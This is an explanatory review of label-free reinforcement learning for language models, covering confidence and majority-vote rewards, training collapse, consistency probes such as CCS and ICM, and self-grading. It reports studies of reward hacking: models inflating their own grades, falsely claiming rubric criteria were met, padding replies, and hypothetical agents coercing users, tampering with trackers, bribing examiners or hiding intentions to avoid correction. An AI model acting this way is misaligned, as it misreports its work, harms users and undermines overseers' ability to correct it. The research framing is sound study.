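Training on self-certainty also improved the model faster at first. After ten updates, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K, compared with 75.8% for the version trained on known answers. But by the end of training, its score had fallen slightly to 79.2%, while the other version's had risen to 82.6%.

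### How the leading answer takes over

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when such training continues. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and "unsupervised" means without human labels. Yuxin Zuo, who led the project, was also the lead author of *TTRL*.

Their analysis of the majority vote starts from the reweighting formula that also describes RLHF, which multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward / β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Replies with the most common answer have a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probability by exp(1/β). The others have a reward of 0, and exp(0) is 1. If p is the total probability of all replies with the leading answer, then

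new p = p × exp(1/β) ÷ [p × exp(1/β) + (1 − p)]

Suppose β is 1, the leading answer starts at 0.60, and each round of training reaches the optimum before the next vote.

| Rounds of training | Leading answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

If the leading answer is right, the model's accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 97%. If it is wrong and the right answer had the remaining 0.40 probability, accuracy falls from 40% to 3%. He et al. call this effect sharpening, because training concentrates probability on the answer that was already most likely.

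This calculation measures drift in each round from the previous round's model. If the penalty stayed tied to the original model, the leading answer's probability would stop at 0.80, but a light penalty would not hold it there. With β at 0.005, the value He and colleagues tested, one round multiplies the odds of the leading answer by exp(200), which makes it practically certain. In their experiments, a penalty of this size delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

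Real training takes one small step between votes, so the model moves only part of the way each time. The researchers checked this on four mathematics problems, training the model on each separately and taking 1,024 answers per vote. The leading answers began with 7% to 15% of the votes. They had 18% to 40% after ten steps, and each had more than 98% after 50.

He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability approaches 1 if the leading answer never changes during training and every update makes progress. The main text defines progress only as an increase in the leading answer's probability. That isn't enough, because the probability could rise from 0.60 to 0.65, 0.675 and so on without ever passing 0.70. The full proof uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

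The first assumption is most likely to hold when a vote includes very many replies. Most of the team's experiments used only eight, and in a vote that small, an answer with 15% of the probability will often lose to one with 12%. The proof also covers only the majority vote. He and colleagues sketch a proof for several other confidence rewards and say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

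### Why accuracy rises and then falls

The theorem by itself predicts that accuracy will rise and then level off. Suppose a model initially gives its leading answer a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 problems. The leading answer is right on 60 of them, and on the other 40 the right answer has the remaining 0.40. Average accuracy before training is then 52%. Once training has raised the probability of every leading answer to 1, accuracy reaches 60% and stays there.

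He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the majority-vote reward and tested it on three sets of American competition problems. At first it did at least as well as a model trained on known answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy on the tests fell. In an extreme version, the researchers took a single vote on each of 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, and accuracy on all three tests dropped to zero.

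The most likely reason is that the questions affect one another. The theorem treats each question separately, but they all share one model, so an update for one question can change the leading answer to another from right to wrong.

Scattered mistakes also protect the model early in training. Suppose the right answer is 391, three of eight replies say 381, and the other five give five different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the three replies that say 381 but correctly gives the other five nothing, so five of the eight rewards are the same as an answer key would give. Once training has led the model to answer 381 in all eight replies, all eight rewards are wrong.

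He and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by tuning four training settings for each of five confidence rewards. The decline came sooner when each vote used more replies. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 replies per problem and within 220 with 16, but it remained stable for a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. With the most stable combination of settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

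They conclude that collapse is inevitable and not an engineering problem, but their results are a little more mixed. Training on self-certainty remained stable in some of the tuning experiments, though it hardly improved the model. In a majority-vote run, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout for a Qwen model that had already been trained on worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These runs might have collapsed later, but the experiments don't establish that.

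In runs of 600 steps, the model collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems, but not when it trained on 32 or 128. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. Training on 32 problems moved the model about half as far from its starting point as training on 512. Training on the 40 questions from one competition improved its scores on that competition and another without a collapse, which supports the original use of TTRL on small sets of test questions.

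They trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, using the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in its answer without changing whether the answer was right.

How soon a model collapses may indicate how well its confidence matches correctness. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on known answers. He et al. propose using a short run of confidence training to choose a model before the longer training on known answers. They say that this needs no answer key, but they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match those from an answer key, so the test as described does need one.

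### Short replies and repeated text

How a model collapses depends on the formula used to measure its confidence. One reward that He and colleagues compared was the probability of the whole reply, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.35, while one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003. The shorter reply receives a reward roughly 13,000 times as large, so the trained model wrote very short answers.

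Averaging over the tokens removes the advantage of short replies but can favour long, repetitive ones. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, so that its average log-probability is −0.22. If the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.06, so the model gets a higher reward without adding new content. Both rewards that used averages of this kind led the model to repeat itself. He and colleagues suggest that an average log-probability would fix the problem of short replies, but one of those two rewards used the same formula.

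Self-certainty is also an average, so a model can raise it by adding text it is confident about. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when a frozen copy of the original model did the scoring. After about 100 updates, the model being trained had learned to follow its answer with an already solved problem, and its accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploitation when the model scored its own replies, as it normally does in Intuitor, and concluded that a reward that changes along with the model prevents it.

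Later experiments contradict this. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's normal method. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Their learning rate was three times that of He and colleagues, which may help explain why the collapse came so early.

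One problem in their tests asked for the sum of the proper divisors (all divisors except the number itself) of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. After 20 training steps, the model solved it correctly. At the end of training, it calculated that 284 ÷ 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors, checked the list repeatedly and gave a wrong answer. Its self-certainty on this problem had risen from 93.7 to 101.6.

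Lu and colleagues also built a small mathematical example in which accuracy rises and then falls, although confidence is the only reward. A model can begin its reply in three ways. The most common beginning is wrong and hesitant, the second is right and fairly confident, and the third is rare, wrong and extremely confident. Their formula gives the probability of each beginning at different training times, which are in arbitrary units.

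| Amount of training | Wrong, hesitant | Right, fairly confident | Wrong, extremely confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 95% |

Training first replaces low-confidence mistakes with right answers, then replaces those answers with mistakes the model makes even more confidently. Real models are far more complicated, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, but the example shows that early success doesn't guarantee that more training will help.

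### Gains that don't depend on the reward

An early gain in score may not show that the model learned anything from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH500 rose by about 21 percentage points. Rewards based on known answers raised it by about 29 points. Random rewards did little or nothing for the Llama and OLMo models they tested.

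Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the ability must already have been in the Qwen model. Shao and colleagues found that the model often reasoned by writing code, even though it couldn't run it, and that its solutions were more often right when it wrote code. Training made it write code more often, whatever the reward. They attribute the effect to the training algorithm, which limits the size of each update in a way that can favour what a model already tends to write.

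He and colleagues obtained a similar result with wrong rewards. They picked 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's leading answers were wrong. After 100 steps, the majority vote was wrong on all of them, yet the model's scores on two competitions improved. In another experiment, they trained the model on six problems, one at a time. Its most confident reply to these problems was usually wrong, but its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. Those two were unusually likely to improve, because the researchers had chosen them from the three problems whose correctness changed in the earlier experiment, where the answers to both had also changed from wrong to right. Both experiments used a Qwen model.

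A fair test of a confidence reward therefore has to include other model families. The next table gives the average scores that Lu and colleagues report for models on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |
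| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |

Training with self-certainty as the reward raised Qwen2.5-Math's score by 10.5 points, compared with 12.1 points when the reward used known answers. On Llama, the gains were 0.2 and 2.9 points. The majority vote did nearly as well as known answers on all three models, so its gains are less likely to be peculiar to Qwen. These scores come from the point in each run when accuracy on separate validation problems was highest. Finding that point requires an answer key, which self-certainty and the majority vote are supposed to make unnecessary.

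Zhao and colleagues reported improvements from self-certainty on Llama and OLMo models. They also tried random rewards, which led to collapse, while self-certainty gave stable gains. So self-certainty can improve a model more than a random reward can, but a higher score on a Qwen model isn't enough to show that self-certainty did better than a random reward would have.

### Whether checking arithmetic counts as external

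He et al. expect more from what they call external rewards, which use a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Their examples include running a program and verifying a mathematical proof with proof-checking software. In such tasks, finding a solution can be much harder than checking one, and the check stays equally reliable as the model changes. They also count predicting the next words of existing text as an external check, though this compares the model's predictions with what people wrote, which may be false.

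They tested the idea on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, one solution is 25 + 3 × 7. Solutions take some searching to find but are quick to check. In the method they call self-verification, the model writes a solution and then answers a second prompt about whether the solution uses the right numbers and reaches the target. Because arithmetic determines whether the solution is right, whatever probability the model gave it, He and colleagues class self-verification as external.

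Their account doesn't make clear what checked the solutions. They first say that the model judges its own solutions, but then say that they computed reward scores with a program that determines whether an expression really reaches the target. If that program supplied the training reward, self-verification would be the same as their comparison method, in which the model trained on the true reward.

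The results suggest that the model supplied the reward and the program only measured how accurate it was. The plots show the self-verification reward separately from the true one. The share of rewards that were correct dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%, whereas a program that evaluated every expression would have been right each time. The reward also depended on the wording of the second prompt. The base model learned with only one of the two prompts tested, while a version already trained to follow instructions learned with both.

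If that reading is right, the reward is intrinsic, because it comes from the learner's own output. Self-verification still worked better than rewarding average log-probability. The model's solutions kept improving, and the accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. This supports asking a model to check a solution instead of measuring its confidence while writing the solution, at least for simple arithmetic. The experiment didn't test a check independent of the model, although the researchers had a program that could have provided one.

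### Rewarding only some confident replies

To address collapse, Lu and colleagues developed Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), which still uses self-certainty but gives less weight to a high average. They had found that when they rewarded only the average certainty of the most certain tenth of tokens in a reply, accuracy rose quickly and then fell sharply, whereas with the least certain tenth the model kept more of its early gain.

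SIF sorts the tokens in each reply from most to least certain and takes ten groups of 100, spread evenly from the top of the list to the bottom. It then compares replies to the same question in pairs. A reply wins if its average certainty is higher in at least eight of the ten groups, so a few hundred extremely certain tokens aren't enough to win. A reply gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others, which means six of the other seven when there are eight replies.

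The method also skips replies with fewer than 550 tokens, and if all the replies to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question. Intuitor, by contrast, almost always reinforces at least one reply.

After training on 7,420 mathematics problems, SIF's final models averaged 39.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 45.3% on Qwen3-1.7B and 26.2% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. All three results were higher than Intuitor's best. On the two Qwen models, SIF also beat training on known answers, by 3.1 and 1.5 points. On Llama, it did worse than training on either known answers or the majority vote. Given the findings on spurious rewards, the Qwen results are less convincing than the Llama result as evidence that SIF identifies right answers.

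The evidence that selection slows collapse is stronger. Between the middle and the end of training, the accuracy of SIF's replies to the training problems fell from 75.2% to 71.1%, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. Lu and colleagues also tested whether simpler changes to Intuitor would have the same effect. When they discarded 40% of replies at random, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.7% and ended at 15.1%. When they rewarded the two replies with the highest self-certainty and gave the rest nothing, accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%.

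But SIF's accuracy had begun to fall. Its main training runs also lasted only 115 steps, while the most stable setting that He and colleagues found lasted about 1,000 before it collapsed. Lu and colleagues used only one random seed and no model larger than 3 billion parameters. The replies that SIF kept for training were only two to five points more accurate than the full set, so its filter is at best a weak guide to which replies are right. SIF's reward does not check whether the answer is correct, so a model can earn the full reward for a long, wrong reply if it is steadily confident throughout.

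## Consistency and self-grading as tests of truth

True statements can't contradict one another, so some researchers have tried to find which of a language model's judgements are true by testing them for consistency. Majority voting compares the model's repeated answers to the same question. Other methods compare its judgements of different statements, or have the model grade its own work and use the grade as its reward.

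### A direction for truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) examined a language model's activations rather than its output. Activations are the numbers the model's network computes while processing a text, and they might carry information about whether a statement is true even when the output is false.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small formula fitted to the activations, gives each statement a probability of being true. The language model itself doesn't change. The most obvious difference between the two statements is the last word, so the researchers first subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for "No". They then look for the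 direction in the activations that minimises

loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first part is for consistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second part rewards confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. The second part wouldn't work alone either, since a probe could satisfy it by calling both statements false.

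| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency part | Confidence part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the probe gives the wrong answer, that cats aren't mammals, but its loss is as good as in the row above. Training on this loss sorts questions into two groups without determining which group means "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. This requires an answer key, though they also describe a way to do without one.

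Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to induce further mistakes. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to its activations still reached 83.8%. This is evidence, though from a single model, that activations can hold information the output loses.

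### Other features that pass the test

Properties other than truth also have this structure. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can achieve a perfect CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question with an even number of words, and do the reverse for the rest. Every question would then match one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss would be zero.

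The proof shows only that such probes exist. A simple probe might be unable to express the property, or training might never find one that does. The Google researchers therefore tested what CCS and two other unsupervised methods found in practice. The task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With these words added, the methods' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

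In a more realistic test, the prompt included a character called Alice who thought that the film review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her view instead of the review's. In a third test, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then reproduced her wrong answers on companies, while classifying other topics well. The other two methods were less affected. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs at all. In the film review test, they could have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched.

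They argue more broadly that better consistency tests may not help. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of those sets of beliefs can be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more logical conditions wouldn't necessarily distinguish that knowledge from the rest. The experiments support this argument only for the methods of 2023, and it remains a conjecture about future ones. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to make features like the added words stand out less by grouping similar statement pairs and normalising each group separately.

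### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a different condition. Jiaxin Wen had also led the study in which human evaluators approved wrong answers, and this project, mostly by Anthropic researchers, tried to do without human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the labels, true or false, that best predict one another and don't contradict. It then trains the model on those labels. The score for a set of labels is

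score = α × sum of log P(each label, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability given by the pretrained model and α sets the balance between the two parts. The contradictions come from simple rules, for instance that two different answers to a sum can't both be right.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims about which of two actions is more harmless. Claims 1 and 2 rank honesty and lying in opposite orders, and claims 3 and 4 do the same for writing correct code and cheating on its tests. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 50, the researchers' starting value. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each direction.

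| Claims labelled true | P of each label | First part | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, correct code | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Lying, cheating | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| Honesty, cheating | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All four | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first two rows are equally free of contradictions, and only what the model learned in pretraining favours the first. The last row scores highest even though it is absurd, because "true" is easy to predict when every other label is "true". Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly, as follows.

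1. Label eight claims at random.
2. Pick another claim, or one labelled earlier, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations for the pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with probability exp(change in score / T).

T is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at first and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. The search usually needed only two to four steps per claim.

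The table compares Llama models that used labels from different sources. The reference labels are the benchmarks' own answers, except in the third row, where they are one crowdworker's choice for each pair.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
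| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Which of two bloggers is male? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% | – |

ICM beat human labels on Alpaca, but the test answers there were the majority choice of four people. It therefore predicted people's approval better than single annotators' choices did, which doesn't mean it was more correct. The blog task is stronger evidence, because the correct answers came from the bloggers' own statements of their gender. Five human annotators identified the gender correctly about 60% of the time.

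To find ICM's limits, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked only which of two poems was better, and ICM identified the preferred poem no more accurately than guessing. ICM can bring out a concept only if the model already associates it with the task, so it can't discover an arbitrary preference like this one.

Wen and colleagues also labelled 5,000 pairs of replies with a faster version of ICM, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another Anthropic reward model gave the scores, so this test too measured predicted approval. When they tested the two reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better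 on average.

### Replications and harder tests

Some of ICM's success may have come from easy tests. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same datasets. On Alpaca, a model shown a single example with a random label scored within a point of one shown several correctly labelled examples. On Alpaca and GSM8K, training the model on its own first guesses, with contradictions removed, worked almost as well as training it on correct labels.

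They also had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the published code and settings that Wen's team confirmed, they saw the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then collapse to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Someone without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop the search. Shrivastava and colleagues found a leak in TruthfulQA as well. Its consistency rule required certain answers to a question to share a label, and those answers also shared a label in the answer key. If one of them was obviously false, the rule revealed that the others were false too.

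In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) then built tests closer to the situations where people would need such methods. Instead of ICM, they ran bootstrapping, which takes less compute and uses the model's predictions from one round as examples for the next. They also tested CCS, other probes, and training on easy labelled questions in the hope that it would carry over to hard ones.

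The first test repeated the Alice problem with mathematics. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when the prompt included a character's agreement with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods. In a test on politicians' statements, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but every method except one kind of ensemble produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

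Another test mixed mathematics with political opinions, such as claims about what a government ought to do. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics, though a good method would be confident only about the mathematics. The team's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers correct. Those labels predict one another well, since someone who knows a person's view on one issue can often guess their view on the next. This is a reason for caution about moral questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies ICM to such questions because agreed answers are hard to construct.

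In the last test, the methods had to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones after seeing few or no malicious examples. Only one method, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one more than 75% of the time. It reached 87% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67% with a smaller one. Combining labelled easy questions with CCS helped in some tests but not in others.

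Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. People would want these methods mainly for questions whose answers they can't check, and the labels would look just as orderly if the method had found political leaning instead of truth.

### A consistent set of false beliefs

Suppose a model has learned the false claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia, that the federal parliament meets in Sydney, that foreign embassies are in Sydney, and that Canberra has none of these. Each claim makes the others more likely, and none contradicts another. If the probe gives each claim a probability of 1 and its negation 0, the CCS loss is zero. ICM could also give a high score to labelling all four claims as true.

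Checking the address of a single embassy would expose the mistake. Once someone establishes that the Japanese embassy is in Canberra, consistency becomes useful, because the claims about the other embassies, the parliament and the capital all become doubtful too. But the first correction has to come from something outside that set of claims.

A model can find some of its mistakes without outside help. If it gives 381 for 17 × 23, it can work out that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, which add up to 391. The check works because the model gets the simpler calculations right. A similar check would fail in the Sydney example, because the related beliefs are all wrong in the same way.

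Theoretical work makes a similar assumption. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) treats a model's consistency, meaning that it gives the same output to inputs that are equivalent for the task, as a measurable proxy for its quality. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. A model that learned the Sydney story from its training text wouldn't meet that condition on Australian geography, and its developers couldn't discover this by comparing its answers with one another.

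### When the grade is the reward

Self-grading removes even the requirement that judgements agree with each other. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies models that answer a question, grade their own answer from 0 to 1, and receive that grade as their reward. Wireheading means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and ignored food.

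They prove that inflating the grade is the better strategy if it always earns the maximum reward of 1, is always available, and doing the task honestly earns at most r on average, with r below 1. Let γ (gamma), a number from 0 up to but not including 1, be how much the next reward counts compared with the present one. Inflating at every step is then worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

If a model does the task honestly once and then maximises its reward, its expected return is at most r + γ/(1 − γ), where r is the average reward for honest work and γ is the discount factor. This is at least 1 − r less than it would get by receiving the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever γ is. If r is 0.7, the model loses at least 0.3 in reward each time it does the task honestly.

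The condition is easy to meet, since few models do a task perfectly. A model that inflates its grades can still do the task well, but a good answer graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1, so the reward no longer gives the model any reason to improve its answers.

To test this, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements.

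| Arrangement | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

On summaries, the self-graded Llama model's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its outside score stayed near 0.05. The control model scored about 0.20. The gap between the average grade and the outside score reached 0.92 for summaries but only about 0.20 for film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic even while inflating its grades.

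The Honest arrangement, in which grades did not affect the reward, shows how much of the inflation came from the reward. Grades were barely inflated in arithmetic or film reviews, and some in both tasks were too low. On summaries the gap was still about 0.55, so considerable apparent overconfidence remained even without the incentive to inflate. Part of it may come from the outside score, which measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary and so would give a low score to a good summary that used different words.

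Self-grading is therefore dangerous when nothing checks the grade. The models trained with the Brier score also stated their own confidence, but their reward depended on how that confidence compared with an answer key. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a direct reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it. Their experiment used two small models and one simple way of cheating, so it doesn't test this.

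### Judging by written principles

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a milder form of self-judgement because people set the standard. They write principles, and a model judges which of two replies follows them better. Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to produce such judgements, and say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets each principle as they intended.

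Developers now use a more detailed version, in which a judge model scores each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. This is harder to exploit than a bare self-grade, but models in training have still learned to exploit it. *OPD Before RL* (October 2026) reports that one model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and that the judge could give these answers high scores. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), a judge was biased towards answers containing self-praise, so the training reward kept rising while a reward without that bias fell or levelled off. Some affected models hardly declined on general tests such as Arena-Hard, so those tests could have missed the problem.

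One remedy is to change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (October 2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training starts, and also describes a method that drops some criteria at random at every step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Another remedy is to require evidence from the judge. *OPD Before RL* regraded suspicious answers with a judge that was told to give no credit for claims of success alone and to quote the passage that met each criterion. It then removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. A quotation proves that the answer contains a derivation, but the derivation still has to be checked.

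## Whether a trained system can have standards of its own

Every method so far has judged a model by a standard people supplied, such as an answer key, a rubric or a formula for confidence. An internal criterion is a standard the system itself applies to decide what is relevant or valid, whether or not training rewards it. A student has one if she keeps checking her sums after the exam. Some researchers think a machine can do without such a criterion if its external reward is good enough. Others think training by reward already produces internal criteria, though often unintended ones. A third group thinks only living things can have them.

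### Rewards from events in the world

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that maximising reward is enough to produce knowledge, perception, language and the other abilities of intelligence. They argue that even a simple goal requires many skills in a complicated world. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would have to tell clean dishes from dirty ones, remember where they go, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. On this view, dirt matters to the robot because noticing it leads to reward, so the robot needs no separate standard of relevance.

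Glukhov (2022) replies in *Reward is not enough* that the robot could also destroy the sources of the kitchen's mess, including the family's children.

Another question is which goals a reward can express. Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, had earlier proposed that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold, without confirming or refuting the proposal itself. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and must turn left at both or right at both. For left-left to beat left-right, a left turn at the second junction must earn more than a right turn, but for right-right to beat right-left,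 a right turn there must earn more. No reward can do both unless it also takes account of the first turn.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues say that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But in a simple weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective makes up for any loss on another.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turn the idea into a plan for future systems. They distinguish human "prejudgement" from grounded rewards. An expert who scores a cake recipe without baking it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty provides a grounded reward, because her report reflects what happened. An agent trained on prejudgements can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached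 medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then went beyond them by generating 100 million more through interaction with a formal proving system.

By this distinction, a thumbs-up for advice about a quarrel is a prejudgement if the user gives it before trying the advice. But grounded rewards don't necessarily track truth either, because Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes, visits and sales as well as error rates and exam results.

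No single signal would suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine them. If the user's goal is to get fitter, the combination might be

reward = a × steps + b × hours of sleep − c × resting heart rate

The user's satisfaction would then adjust the network, including the weights a, b and c. If she complained that too much walking had hurt her knee, the weight on steps would fall. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the system optimises user feedback at the top level and measurable events at the lower level. A small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning.

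They also see this as a safety measure. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to step in.

### Agents that interfere with the measurement

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also expects powerful AI to come from agents of this kind. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could force her to exercise. It could also attach her tracker to a paint shaker, which would add 96,000 steps in eight hours at 200 shakes a minute. An agent given five years to improve her Spanish exam result could gather money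 to bribe or threaten the examiner.

User feedback is a measurement too, so an agent could raise its reward by pressuring the user into giving good feedback. Byrnes argues that choosing the weights more cleverly does not help if every available combination rewards some kind of dangerous behaviour.

Developers normally deal with such problems by watching an agent, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time. It would fail once an agent could plan well enough to foresee and prevent the correction, for example by hiding its intentions. Silver and Sutton's answer about paperclips depends on people noticing the problem and still being able to change the reward.

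A reward can also go wrong without any interference. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A user may want to be healthy and believe that walking will make her so. If the reward treats steps as a goal in themselves, the agent will keep encouraging her to walk even after her doctor has told her to rest.

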